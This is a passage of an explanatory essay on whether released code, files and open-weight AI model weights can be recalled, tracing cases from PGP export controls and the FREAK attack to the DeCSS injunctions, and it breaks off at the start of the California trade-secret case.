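# Can Released Code, Files and AI Model Weights Be Recalled? The Record from PGP to Open-Weight Models

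## What it means to recall a digital file

Recalling a product means withdrawing it after release so that people who have it can no longer use it. Carmakers and drug companies do this routinely. Publishers, courts and governments have sometimes wanted to do the same with a digital artifact, meaning a program, data file, design file or anything else that a computer can copy exactly. The best-known attempts involved PGP, an encryption program that fell under US export controls; DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs that film companies fought in court; and the printable-gun files of the group Defense Distributed. The issue has returned because several AI developers now publish their models as files that anyone may download and keep.

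### How a physical recall works

A car recall in the United States starts from a list of owners. The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the rules. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the agency, writes to the owners by first-class mail within 60 days, and offers a free repair. It then counts the repaired cars quarterly for two years and annually for the next three. The agency processed 1,000 such recalls in 2023, covering over 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment.

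Medicines carry similar identifiers. According to guidance from FDA, the US drug regulator, titled *Product Identifiers Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act Questions and Answers* (2021), nearly every prescription package must carry a product code, a serial number unique to that package, a lot number and an expiry date. A company that recalls a drug chooses how far down the chain of wholesalers, retailers and consumers the recall reaches, which FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022) calls the depth of recall. If the recall reaches consumers, patients compare the lot number on the label with the one in the notice, and the company may ask them to return the medicine to the shop.

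Even with this system, many recalled cars never come back for repair. Between 2010 and 2022, the major manufacturers had dealt with 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall, and the highest rate in any year was 69%. The rate was roughly 80% where the repair was ready within 60 days and roughly 50% where owners had to wait a year. Older cars generally had lower rates than new ones. NHTSA suggests that this is because older cars change owners and are no longer taken to the franchised dealers who hold the original buyer's address. So recalls become less effective as the manufacturer loses track of who has the product. The publisher of a file on the open internet usually has no list of owners, even when the file is first released.

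A second difference, which probably matters more, is that files can be copied. If recalled cars are much alike, repairing 61% of them removes roughly 61% of the danger, because the unrepaired cars don't multiply. A file that survives on one computer can be copied a thousand times by the evening, and every copy is identical to the original.

### Hosts, mirrors and hosted services

A host is a computer that stores a file and sends it to those who request it, or a company that runs such computers for others, such as GitHub for code and Hugging Face for AI models. A mirror is a copy that someone other than the original publisher offers for download. A takedown is the removal of a file from one site, whether by request, by order or by the host's own decision.

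How much a takedown achieves depends on how people share the file. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, traces this through the history of music copying. The first large collections of music files sat on central servers, often at universities and companies. Copyright holders wrote to the operators and sued a few of them, and the sites soon disappeared from the mainstream, because a central server is a single point of failure. Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers and kept only the searchable index on central servers. Courts targeted the index, ordering Napster first to refuse certain searches and later to police the whole network, and users left as the catalogue shrank. Gnutella had no central server even for the index. A newcomer needed only the internet address of one or a few participants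 to reach, in principle, all the rest. A fully peer-to-peer network like this has no operator whom a court could order to switch it off.

Biddle and colleagues assumed that some users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that users will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link users. From this they concluded that copying networks would survive legal attack in some form. They also considered fingerprints, which are hidden marks that differ in each buyer's copy and are the closest thing a file can have to a serial number. A fingerprint can lead an investigator to the buyer who leaked the file, but it cannot bring back the copies that other people have since made, and several buyers who compare their copies can damage the mark.

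A hosted service works differently from a file that changes hands. The user sends a request over the internet, the provider's computers do the work, and only the answer comes back. The user never has the program, so the provider can alter it for everyone or turn it off. In June 2026, for example, a US government directive led the AI company Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as "recalling a commercial model".

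### Five meanings of withdrawal

People can mean quite different things when they say a file "has been withdrawn". The European Union faced this ambiguity when it drafted a "right to be forgotten" for personal data. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2013), the EU's network-security agency, ENISA, asked lawmakers whether it was enough to make the data inaccessible to the public or whether it had to be deleted completely. For programs, designs and models, it helps to separate five meanings.

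1. Ending official distribution. The publisher stops offering the file. Everyone who already has it keeps it, and mirrors carry on.
2. Removing public copies. Hosts take the file down, or search engines stop pointing to it. Private copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again.
3. Destroying all copies. Every holder deletes the file, including backups and copies on disconnected drives.
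4. Making use unlawful. A statute or court order changes what a holder risks by using or sharing the file. The file itself still works.
5. Making the copies useless. The copies survive but no longer do anything of value.

Satellite broadcasters were already using the last of these when Biddle and colleagues wrote. A broadcaster must send the same decryption key to every subscriber, possibly millions of them, and some subscriber will leak it. So the broadcasters changed the key every few seconds, which made a leaked key useless almost at once. The exceptions were when the network sharing the key was very fast, or when someone had stored the scrambled broadcast to unlock later. The method works because the key depends on something the broadcaster still controls, but a file that runs by itself on the holder's own computer doesn't depend on anything its publisher controls.

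Only destroying all copies or making them useless is a recall in the strict sense. The other three create friction, meaning added cost, delay or risk that reduces use while the copies still exist. Friction can still be worthwhile. In *The right to be forgotten*, a study for ENISA, Druschel, Backes and Tirtea (2012) judged that a complete technical means of enforcing deletion on the open internet was "generally impossible". They proposed instead that search engines and sharing services in the EU filter out references to the forgotten material, which would leave all copies in place.

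An artifact is irrecallable when no one can recall it because independent copies exist that no one can trace or delete. A file can be irrecallable even if almost no one uses it. The later sections test each case against the five meanings, since a campaign that failed to destroy the copies may still have reduced the number of people who used them.

### The arithmetic of surviving copies

Some simple probability shows why destroying all copies is so much harder than destroying most of them. Suppose $n$ people hold a file and each deletes it with probability $d$, independently of the others. The probability that every copy vanishes is $d$ multiplied by itself $n$ times:

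$$P(\text{no copy survives}) = d^n$$

If $n = 1{,}000$ people hold a file and each independently deletes it with probability $d = 0.99$, a far higher rate than any car recall has achieved, the chance that all of them delete it is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. The expected number who keep it is $n(1-d)$, which is ten. At the same 99% rate, the chance that everyone deletes the file falls below one half once there are 69 holders. For even odds with 1,000 holders, each would have to delete it with a probability of about 0.9993.

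The independence assumption does a lot of work here, and in real cases it is false in more than one direction.

Assuming that copies are deleted independently can make recall look too unlikely, because many copies often depend on one decision. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 99% chance of deletion, the chance of deleting them all is about one in 23,000. If a single company holds all 1,000 on its servers and has a 99% chance of complying with an order, that chance rises to 99%. Such concentration is common. Biddle and colleagues cited measurements of Gnutella, nominally a network of equals, in which a tiny fraction of hosts supplied most of the content because most users downloaded without sharing anything. A few targeted legal actions could therefore remove much of what the public could reach.

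The assumption can also make the result too hopeful. People who went looking for a file that somebody wants to suppress are often the most determined to keep it. When holders differ, the formula becomes $d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots \times d_n$, and a single holder who will never delete makes the product zero.

The formula treats $n$ as fixed, but after the deletion, whoever holds the ten copies expected to survive can pass the file on. If every holder gives it to two new people a week, ten copies become 810 in four weeks and 2,430 in five, more than existed before the campaign began. Biddle and colleagues expected something similar if the courts closed the big public networks. People would share files within groups of friends instead, and since most people belong to several groups, popular files would spread from one to the next. Such copies are also very hard to detect. According to ENISA's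 conclusions, as Runnegar (2012) extracted them for a web-standards mailing list, technical means cannot prevent unauthorised copies of published personal information "or even observe" their creation. Whoever runs the deletion campaign therefore doesn't know $n$ and can't confirm success, even in the unlikely event that every copy is gone.

This reasoning is much weaker for a file with only three holders. At $d = 0.99$ the chance of deleting all three copies is 0.97, and the small number also helps in ways the formula leaves out. The owner can name the three people, ask each whether they passed the file on, get a court order against all of them at once, and have someone inspect their machines. Biddle and colleagues explicitly limited their argument to items distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. A leaked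 file can often be recalled in its first hours, but becomes irrecallable at some later point that nobody can date exactly.

### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has them and a few smaller things can run the model on suitable hardware. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a language model as open-weight only if its developer also provides the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it.

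A developer can release a model as hosted or open-weight. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, while an open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, also describes other options, such as hosted models that customers may adjust for their own purposes, and releases that include the training data and code. For recall, the important difference is whether users can download the weights. The provider of a hosted model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

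Bengio and colleagues state that released weights "cannot be recalled", but that takedowns by platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face are a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has rehosted or stored. Of the five meanings of recall, they therefore rule out destroying all copies but see value in removing public ones. Ending official distribution has less effect on people who already hold a copy, but it does have some. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build search software on fully open models, an organisation can keep using and training a version it already has after the developer stops publishing new ones, but without the original data and training recipes it may eventually reach a "dead end". Developers can also embed a fingerprint, a signal that helps trace modified versions of a model back to their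 source, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says such signals are harder to sustain in weights that users control than in a hosted model.

The copying argument also applies to weights, since they are files and can be copied exactly. But weights differ from the older files in other ways. DeCSS was short enough to print on a T-shirt, whereas a large model's weights are far too big for that, and nobody could rewrite them from memory. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost, but anyone who lost the last copy would have to pay it in full to replace them. Large models also need expensive hardware to run, and newer models soon surpass them. These differences could limit who keeps the weights, who can use them and how long they are worth using, even where destroying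 every copy is not feasible.

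## PGP and the export controls on encryption

PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, is a program for encrypting email and files that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. Each user has two related keys, which are long numbers. Anyone can scramble a message to her with her public key, but only her private key can unscramble it, so they never have to meet to agree on a secret. She can also sign a message with her private key, which lets readers check who wrote it. Zimmermann (2023) recalled in a conference talk that he wrote PGP for human rights workers under autocratic governments and meant it to withstand the intelligence agencies of the superpowers.

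### Encryption as a munition

US export controls already barred anyone from sending encryption programs to foreigners without a government licence. Encryption was on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that when the system took shape after the Second World War, almost the only buyers of encryption were armies and governments. The Allies had also just seen how much reading an enemy's messages could help in a war. Each munitions licence was for one product and one customer, and took weeks or months to get. The State Department could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy something equivalent elsewhere.

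Officials didn't expect the controls to stop the spread of strong encryption permanently. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, they wanted to delay that spread and to learn what companies were building while there was still time to influence it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run. The law didn't limit encryption inside the United States, so Americans could use and copy PGP freely throughout. It would therefore be unfair to judge the policy only by whether every copy stayed in the country.

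### The release and the investigation

PGP reached the internet in June 1991, when someone posted it to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Zimmermann always said he had not posted it. The Independent reported that a friend had sent it to computer bulletin boards. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told The Irish Times (*Zimmermann case dropped*) that Zimmermann never exported it intentionally but "gave it to friends" as a political statement. By the time that article appeared, PGP was available worldwide.

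The government held that publishing a program on the internet amounts to exporting it. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and a grand jury in San Jose looked into the case. The prosecutor, William Keane, announced on 11 January 1996 that he was dropping the case, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) recorded. He charged nobody and gave no reasons.

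Dubois guessed at the reasons for the decision in an email following up on Zimmermann's own reaction. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. Or the government might not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting a program on an American site isn't an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Both sides warned against reading the decision as permission. Keane cautioned people "against concluding the Internet is now free for export", in a remark to the Wall Street Journal that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list. Dubois told readers they would probably be prosecuted if they tried it.

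A conviction would have punished Zimmermann and might have deterred the next programmer, but it would not have removed the copies already made. People abroad who had PGP would have kept using it, and any American could lawfully have kept the original. The prosecution could have achieved withdrawal only in the fourth of its five meanings, making use or sharing unlawful, and only for people sending copies out of the country.

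### The same code on paper and on disk

During the investigation, an engineer named Phil Karn tested the limits of the export rules. In early 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code (the human-readable text of a program) for several strong encryption methods. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same listings. Karn (1994) wrote that the disk held nothing that wasn't in the book, so the only question was whether magnetic media differ from paper.

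The department decided that they do. Robinson (1994), who ran its licensing office, replied that the disk was a "defense article", since each listing now sat in its own file and a user could easily turn it into a working program. That October, an official refused Karn's appeal and called the code "strategic" (State Department, 1994). Another official gave the fullest explanation the following June, writing that the government controlled the disk because it could encrypt messages, not because of any information it might contain (State Department, 1995). Schneier objected in *Electronic Speech* that the code on a disk of the same listings was not ready to run.

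Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) mocks the ruling as a belief that only Americans can type, and points out that the code had been on foreign websites for years. The book's first edition had sold 30,800 copies and its second 34,300 by the time Karn testified to Congress, according to the *1997 Congressional Hearings*.

Still, Robinson had a point about convenience, and the later history of PGP gives a rough measure of it. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a 900-page book at Zimmermann's request. He wanted the book as evidence for a trial, because he thought a jury would find it hard to convict him of publishing something anyone could buy in a bookshop. The press asked the State Department for the same ruling Karn had got, and began shipping to overseas resellers without waiting for an answer. Zimmermann says the department never replied.

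After the case closed, Zimmermann founded a company to sell PGP and again printed the source code, this time to get a new version abroad. The source now ran to about 5,000 pages. Gene Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls preparing a parcel of the printed volumes in 1997 and handing it over at a meeting of activists. Someone there sent it by FedEx, and a few days later a Swedish website displayed the shipping slip. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and spent about 1,000 hours correcting the scanning errors by hand, since a single wrong character can break a program. Zimmermann's engineers then wrote software that fixed the most common errors and published that as a book too. Its first page was short enough to correct by hand and contained a program for repairing the second page. With these tools, the job took 30 hours.

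Getting around the ban on electronic export took the volunteers roughly half a year of one person's time at first, and less than a week each time after that. Once one person had done it, everyone else abroad could copy the result without repeating the work. The ban was therefore a very weak obstacle, although it would have been a much greater one for somebody without volunteers.

Export officials looked into the parcel. Hoffman says that two weeks later they told the company's lawyer that selling a book is legal. He credits the episode with getting encryption off the Munitions List, but Lewis, a Commerce Department official, dated its removal to 30 December 1996, before the book went abroad. The exemption for paper was not entirely secure either. Phil Karn noted on another mailing list that the government had reserved the right to control printed code in the future.

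### Foreign programmers wrote their own

Many foreigners didn't need American code, though the argument about book and disk assumed they did. They could write their own encryption programs from published research. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes companies abroad doing this with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own public standard.

Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, began counting encryption products in 1993. By December 1997 its list held 656 from outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the count in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* by searching the web and trade literature and asking on specialist mailing lists. They found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, including at least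 54 that used IDEA, a Swiss design.

Some companies built their business on selling the strong encryption that American rules kept out of exported browsers. German banks could not get it in the browsers of Netscape or Microsoft, so a German firm, Brokat, sold it to them. An official advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, estimated that within about four years Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that took the traffic from a weak exported browser and encrypted it with a 128-bit key, so its customers could have strong encryption and still use the American browser.

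These counts call for some caution. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of its authors worked for Network Associates, which sold security software. A count of products is also a poor measure of how many people use them. The National Research Council found that Trusted Information Systems had obtained fewer than a tenth of the foreign products on its list and knew the others only from brochures. The Council's committee read some of those brochures and found poor designs, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key. But it didn't think similar American products were better on average. Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought or downloaded many of the foreign products, also judged the quality comparable.

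Even if one discounts the total heavily, it means that recalling every copy of PGP would not have removed the capability it provided. If the government had somehow deleted every foreign copy in 1996, strong encryption would still have been on sale in London and Munich, because the knowledge of how to write it was in journals and bookshops.

### The delay in ordinary software

Most people never installed PGP or a German add-on. They used whatever encryption came with their browser or operating system, and a few American companies made those. A supplier that many users depend on and a government can control is a chokepoint. The export controls had far more effect on these suppliers than on PGP.

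US export rules limited the strength of encryption by the length of its key. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the US government, agreed with the Commerce Department and a leading encryption company on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was already too few to be secure. In January 1996 a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit key would take up to 2,700 years. A 128-bit key has $2^{88}$ times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, too many to search this way.

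In 1996, Netscape sold a version of its leading web browser in shops in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys. The version on its website could use only 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. According to the National Research Council, far more Americans used the downloaded version because it was much more convenient, so the export rule also weakened encryption within the United States. Microsoft likewise shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. American users could replace it, but the Council expected that many would not.

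Companies could have sold a stronger product at home, but they made about half of their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions was expensive. Diffie and Landau add that a stronger domestic version would have shown foreign customers that they were getting a weaker one.

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial" effect in slowing the use of encryption around the world. Foreign firms had many specialised products but very few general-purpose programs with encryption built in, and big corporate customers were unlikely to rely on free software from the internet with no established vendor behind it. Opponents of the controls largely agreed that they were effective. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by privacy campaigners, calls them the most powerful obstacle to the free flow of encryption. Diffie and Landau, who welcomed the end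 of the policy, say it succeeded for forty years out of fifty.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the law caused. The Council observed that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, and suspected that indifference partly explained the low use everywhere. But the United States is an imperfect comparison, because the controls had weakened American products too.

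The export controls could still have some effect while PGP circulated freely, probably because of how intelligence agencies collect messages. They scan huge volumes of traffic, and their equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If only a few people encrypt, their messages stand out and the rest of the traffic remains readable. Encryption that is on by default for everybody, even if it is fairly weak, hinders this kind of collection much more than an excellent program that few people use.

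### Why the government gave way

Relaxing the controls took more than three years. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. At first this changed little. Karn's disk still needed a licence. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In September 1998 the government eased exports of 56-bit products further, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

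The larger change came with the rules of 14 January 2000, which largely removed limits based on key length. Companies could export retail products after a single technical review, and anyone could put freely available source code on the web after notifying the government. Karn let the court dismiss his case because the new rules gave him what he wanted.

Officials presented this as an adjustment to a changed market rather than a defeat. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* said the market for security products had "grown and changed", and stressed that the government still examined products before sale, received reports afterwards, and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and countries of concern.

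People outside the administration gave more varied explanations. Zimmermann thinks the coming presidential election mattered, because the Democrats needed California and nearly all of Silicon Valley wanted the controls gone. Diffie and Landau point to the growth of internet commerce, the sharing of source code by programmers around the world, and the military's wish to buy commercial software with decent security. Congress was also close to acting. A bill to free encryption exports had passed five House committees in 1999, and a sponsor of a similar Senate bill told the chamber that the bill would allow immediate export of strong products if foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Meanwhile, the courts were hearing constitutional challenges by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger. The surveys of foreign products were direct evidence for the argument about availability,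 and George Washington University, which published the last survey, says that survey "arguably" helped to change the rules.

PGP was one of many embarrassments for the administration over export controls. It had shown early that a strong encryption program could spread and remain available, but the administration kept the controls for four more years after dropping the case against Zimmermann, and relaxed them when large companies were losing business.

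### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The government had more trouble with code left over from its own policy. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server agree on a cipher. Because exported browsers could use only weak ciphers, programmers built support for these "export-grade" ciphers into servers everywhere. The reason for supporting them disappeared in 2000, but the code remained in many places.

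In March 2015 researchers announced an attack on these leftovers, called FREAK. An attacker who can intercept the connection changes the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. A server that still supports it answers with a 512-bit key for RSA, a public-key cipher that needs much longer keys than the ones above. A modern browser should reject this key, but bugs in several let it through. The attacker then works out the private half of the key and can read or alter the traffic. Feisty Duck, in an explanation of the attack, said such a key could be broken in hours for as little as $100. Some servers also used one weak key for a very long time, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

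Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers still accepted the export ciphers.

| Servers using HTTPS (the web's secure protocol) | 3 March 2015 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All at public addresses | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Matthew Green, who helped to coordinate the disclosure, named some of them in *Attack of the week* (2015), including the websites of the NSA and the White House and the FBI's page for public tips. He noted that most of the affected servers with trusted certificates seemed to belong to content distribution networks, companies that deliver web pages for many sites. That probably explains the steep fall in the first row, since a handful of companies could fix millions of servers. The popular sites in the last row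 barely improved in the same week, presumably because many separate owners had to act. Another attack that spring, Logjam, exploited the export-grade version of a different method for agreeing on keys.

The export rules were not the only cause, since FREAK also needed the browser bugs. But the episode shows that unwanted code can survive even when nobody tries to preserve it. These ciphers lasted fifteen years because nobody was responsible for removing them.

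### What the authorities feared and what followed

In 1995 the State Department told Karn that failing to control source code like his would jeopardise national security. The FBI feared losing its wiretaps, and throughout the 1990s it pressed for encryption the authorities could unlock. After 2000 strong encryption spread to browsers, online banking and company networks, much as both agencies had expected.

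The public record contains little evidence that the worst fears about the spread of encryption came true. Diffie and Landau report no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few weeks after the attacks, a senator proposed new controls, but he dropped the idea after finding no support from the administration or colleagues. Intelligence agencies also found other sources of information. Much of the useful information about terrorists came from knowing who was calling whom, which encrypting the content doesn't hide. According to Zimmermann, the NSA also turned to breaking into the devices at either end of a conversation.

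But the FBI's complaint returned after Apple and Google announced in September 2014 that their phones would encrypt stored data by default (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). James Comey, then the FBI's director, objected that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law". By then, strong encryption had been free for 23 years to anyone willing to install it. Comey was alarmed that people would now have it without doing anything. The export controls had managed to hold back this kind of built-in encryption in the 1990s.

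Nearly all of these accounts come from people who opposed the controls, and agencies seldom disclose which messages they could not read. The absence of a visible disaster is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is a poor measure of how many ordinary investigations have stalled.

PGP was also unusually hard to control. The whole program fitted into a book, and its methods were public, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent without seeing the original. Millions of law-abiding people and businesses had reasons to want encryption, which gave the campaign against the controls money and votes. A file that is large, expensive to recreate and of interest to few might have been easier to control, but the PGP case alone can't show which of these features mattered most.

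## DeCSS and the court orders against it

DeCSS is a small program that removes the encryption from DVDs. It appeared in October 1999, when American export rules on encryption were about to loosen. Film companies, rather than a government, tried to suppress it. They could use a recent statute that Congress had written for this kind of case. The judge considered at length whether a court order could still achieve anything once copies were widespread.

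The studios began selling DVDs in 1997. They worried that buyers would make perfect copies, so they scrambled nearly all the discs with an encryption method called the Content Scramble System (CSS). A player needs secret keys to unscramble the film. A licensing body, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), gave each manufacturer its own master key. In return, the manufacturer paid a modest fee, agreed to secrecy and promised that its players would show films but not copy them. Every player sold, including programs that played DVDs on ordinary computers, therefore contained the keys.

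A 15-year-old Norwegian named Jon Johansen and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms took one of those players apart and found the keys and the method, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes* (2000). DeCSS used them to copy a film, unscrambled, onto a computer's hard disk. Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, doubted that this was Johansen's only aim, since DeCSS ran on Windows.

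Copying a film this way was still slow work. The studios' expert unscrambled *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, but the file took up several gigabytes. He used another free program to shrink it to fit on a CD, then spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture. Trading the film with a stranger for a copy of *The Matrix* took about six more hours. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS on a particular film and sending it over the internet. Kaplan relied instead on the fact that advertisements for unscrambled films had multiplied soon after the program came out. A few other programs could unscramble DVDs, but he found that DeCSS worked on more discs than any of them.

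### Takedown letters, mirrors and T-shirts

DeCSS first appeared online on 6 October 1999, and its source code followed about three weeks later. According to the California Court of Appeal in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), film industry lawyers sent 66 letters to websites and internet providers between 4 and 23 November, and about 25 of the sites came down. Johansen removed the program from his site, but a link to it was back there a month later. By 27 December, when the DVD CCA sued in California, it had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries that had carried DeCSS or linked to it, and about 93 of them still did.

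The letters worked on somewhat more than a third of the sites that received them, a respectable rate for letters with no court order behind them. But people had been discussing how to spread such code since the summer. In July, when users of Slashdot, a news site for programmers, discussed newly released code for reading DVDs, one of them advised downloading it and spreading it as widely as possible, so that others would have it even if using it turned out to be illegal. The lawsuit encouraged more people to spread the code. Protesters handed out disks at the courthouse the day after the filing, sold T-shirts with part of the code on the back, and held contests for ideas on how to distribute it. The industry also helped by accident. Openlaw's *DeCSS*, a page that followed the litigation, noted that the plaintiffs' court papers listed many sites offering the program, and that one declaration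 included source code for CSS.

Two judges issued preliminary injunctions within a day of each other in January 2000. Kaplan ordered three defendants in New York to take DeCSS down, and William Elfving ordered the defendants in California to do the same. The Register's *DeCSS temporarily banned from the Net* reported that neither judge banned links to DeCSS. Elfving thought a ban on links would be too broad, while Kaplan refused to consider one because the studios had not asked for it in their written motion.

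The main New York defendant was Eric Corley, who published *2600*, a magazine and website for hackers. He took the program down but kept his links to other people's copies, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". He also urged readers around the world to set up mirrors, and by July 2000 his list had grown to nearly 500 addresses. In August, after a trial, Kaplan made the ban permanent and extended it to links. Corley's site then replaced the links with a plain list of more than 200 addresses that readers could paste into a browser. Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* (2000) put the delay from nine months of litigation at "about two seconds".

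That estimate is fair for someone already on Corley's site, but it leaves out people who never reached the site. Nobody counted how many would-be users gave up or how many site owners decided not to post the program after reading about the case.

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged the order with an online Gallery of CSS Descramblers, which collected different ways of writing down how to unscramble a DVD. It included versions in several programming languages, one of which he had invented and no computer could yet run. He testified for Corley, and according to *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*, his exhibits included a description in plain English and one of the T-shirts. Schoen (2004) wrote that he had anonymously contributed the gallery's best-known item in 2001, instructions for decrypting a DVD written as 456 stanzas of haiku.

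Touretzky argued that all of these forms conveyed the same ideas, so it made no sense for a court to ban the program but allow the English description. His argument resembles Phil Karn's test with the textbook and the floppy disk. Kaplan accepted that the different forms carried the same ideas, but replied that the law was concerned with what the program made a computer do. He added that Touretzky had admitted his argument could equally mean that the order was too narrow. A lecture slide titled *Other DeCSS Issues* took up that possibility, warning that the T-shirts and the gallery, including the haiku, would all break the law by the appeal court's reasoning.

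The gallery makes the program harder to recall, because a search for identical files will not find a poem, and a competent programmer can turn the poem back into code. But this takes skill and time, and most people who wanted to copy a film would not have bothered when they could download the finished program in a few clicks.

### The poisoned well and the burning pasture

The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids offering the public any technology designed mainly to get around access controls on copyrighted works. They did not have to show that Corley had copied a film or helped a particular person copy one.

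Corley argued that publishing code is speech and that any harm would depend on what other people later chose to do with it. To judge how closely publication and harm were connected, Kaplan compared two kinds of epidemic. In the first, people fall ill from drinking at one poisoned well, and closing the well ends the outbreak. He thought traditional book piracy was like this, because a pirate needed a printing press, which the copyright holder could trace and shut down. In the second, the disease passes from person to person, so finding the first patient does little to stop it. DeCSS spread this way, since each person who received it could pass on perfect copies of the program and of any film it had unlocked.

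Kaplan also said that digital copying is harder to contain than a contagious disease. Sick people usually seek treatment, but people who have a tool for unlocking DVDs do not suffer from it, have no reason to identify themselves, and may profit from using it. He concluded that once such a tool was widely available, there was no practical way to stop each misuse, so Congress could reasonably act against its distribution.

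This argument supports stopping publication before it happens. It supports less well an order against a single website ten months after publication, when the program had already passed from person to person. Corley's lawyers said an injunction would be like locking the barn door after the horse had gone. Kaplan admitted that the possibility had "troubled" him, but gave several reasons for issuing the order anyway.

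Kaplan reasoned that if wide copying made an injunction pointless, a defendant who feared one would have a reason to get as many other people as possible to break the law first, which is more or less what Corley had done. He also thought courts should be sceptical when defendants claim that all the possible damage has already happened.

Kaplan's main answer to the objection that DeCSS was already available elsewhere was that an injunction is directed at the defendant before the court. He reasoned that a wildfire heading for a neighbour's pasture does not excuse someone who is about to burn it, even if part of it is already alight. Corley's site had many visitors, and on any given day one of them might obtain DeCSS there for the first time. Kaplan also expected others to learn from the ruling that the courts could act against them too.

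The argument about incentives seems right to me as a matter of principle, and it doesn't depend on how many copies exist.

The comparison with the pasture holds only if some of the pasture is still unburned, because burning a field that has already burned does its owner no harm. Corley's list had nearly 500 other addresses, so anyone determined to find the program would have found it. The order could only matter for casual visitors, and Kaplan had no figures on how many there were.

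The judge also banned links to sites that posted DeCSS, hoping to make foreign sites harder to find from the United States. Foreign sites were largely out of reach. The studios could sue American sites directly, so banning links to those added little. Because links are so important to the web, he limited the ban to people who knew that the linked site carried an unlawful tool and who linked to it in order to spread that tool.

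In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the whole order. It agreed that code can be speech but treated the ban as a rule about what DeCSS does. The judges noted that the program was still widely available. They described the choice as between "two unattractive alternatives", restricting some communication or tolerating some decryption, and left the policy to Congress. Neither court had much power over Johansen, whom Norwegian courts acquitted in 2003.

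### The California trade-secret case

In California, the DVD CCA had instead claimed that CSS was a trade secret, which state law defines as information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. One of the defendants, Andrew Bunner, had put DeCSS on his website because he thought it would be useful to Linux users.

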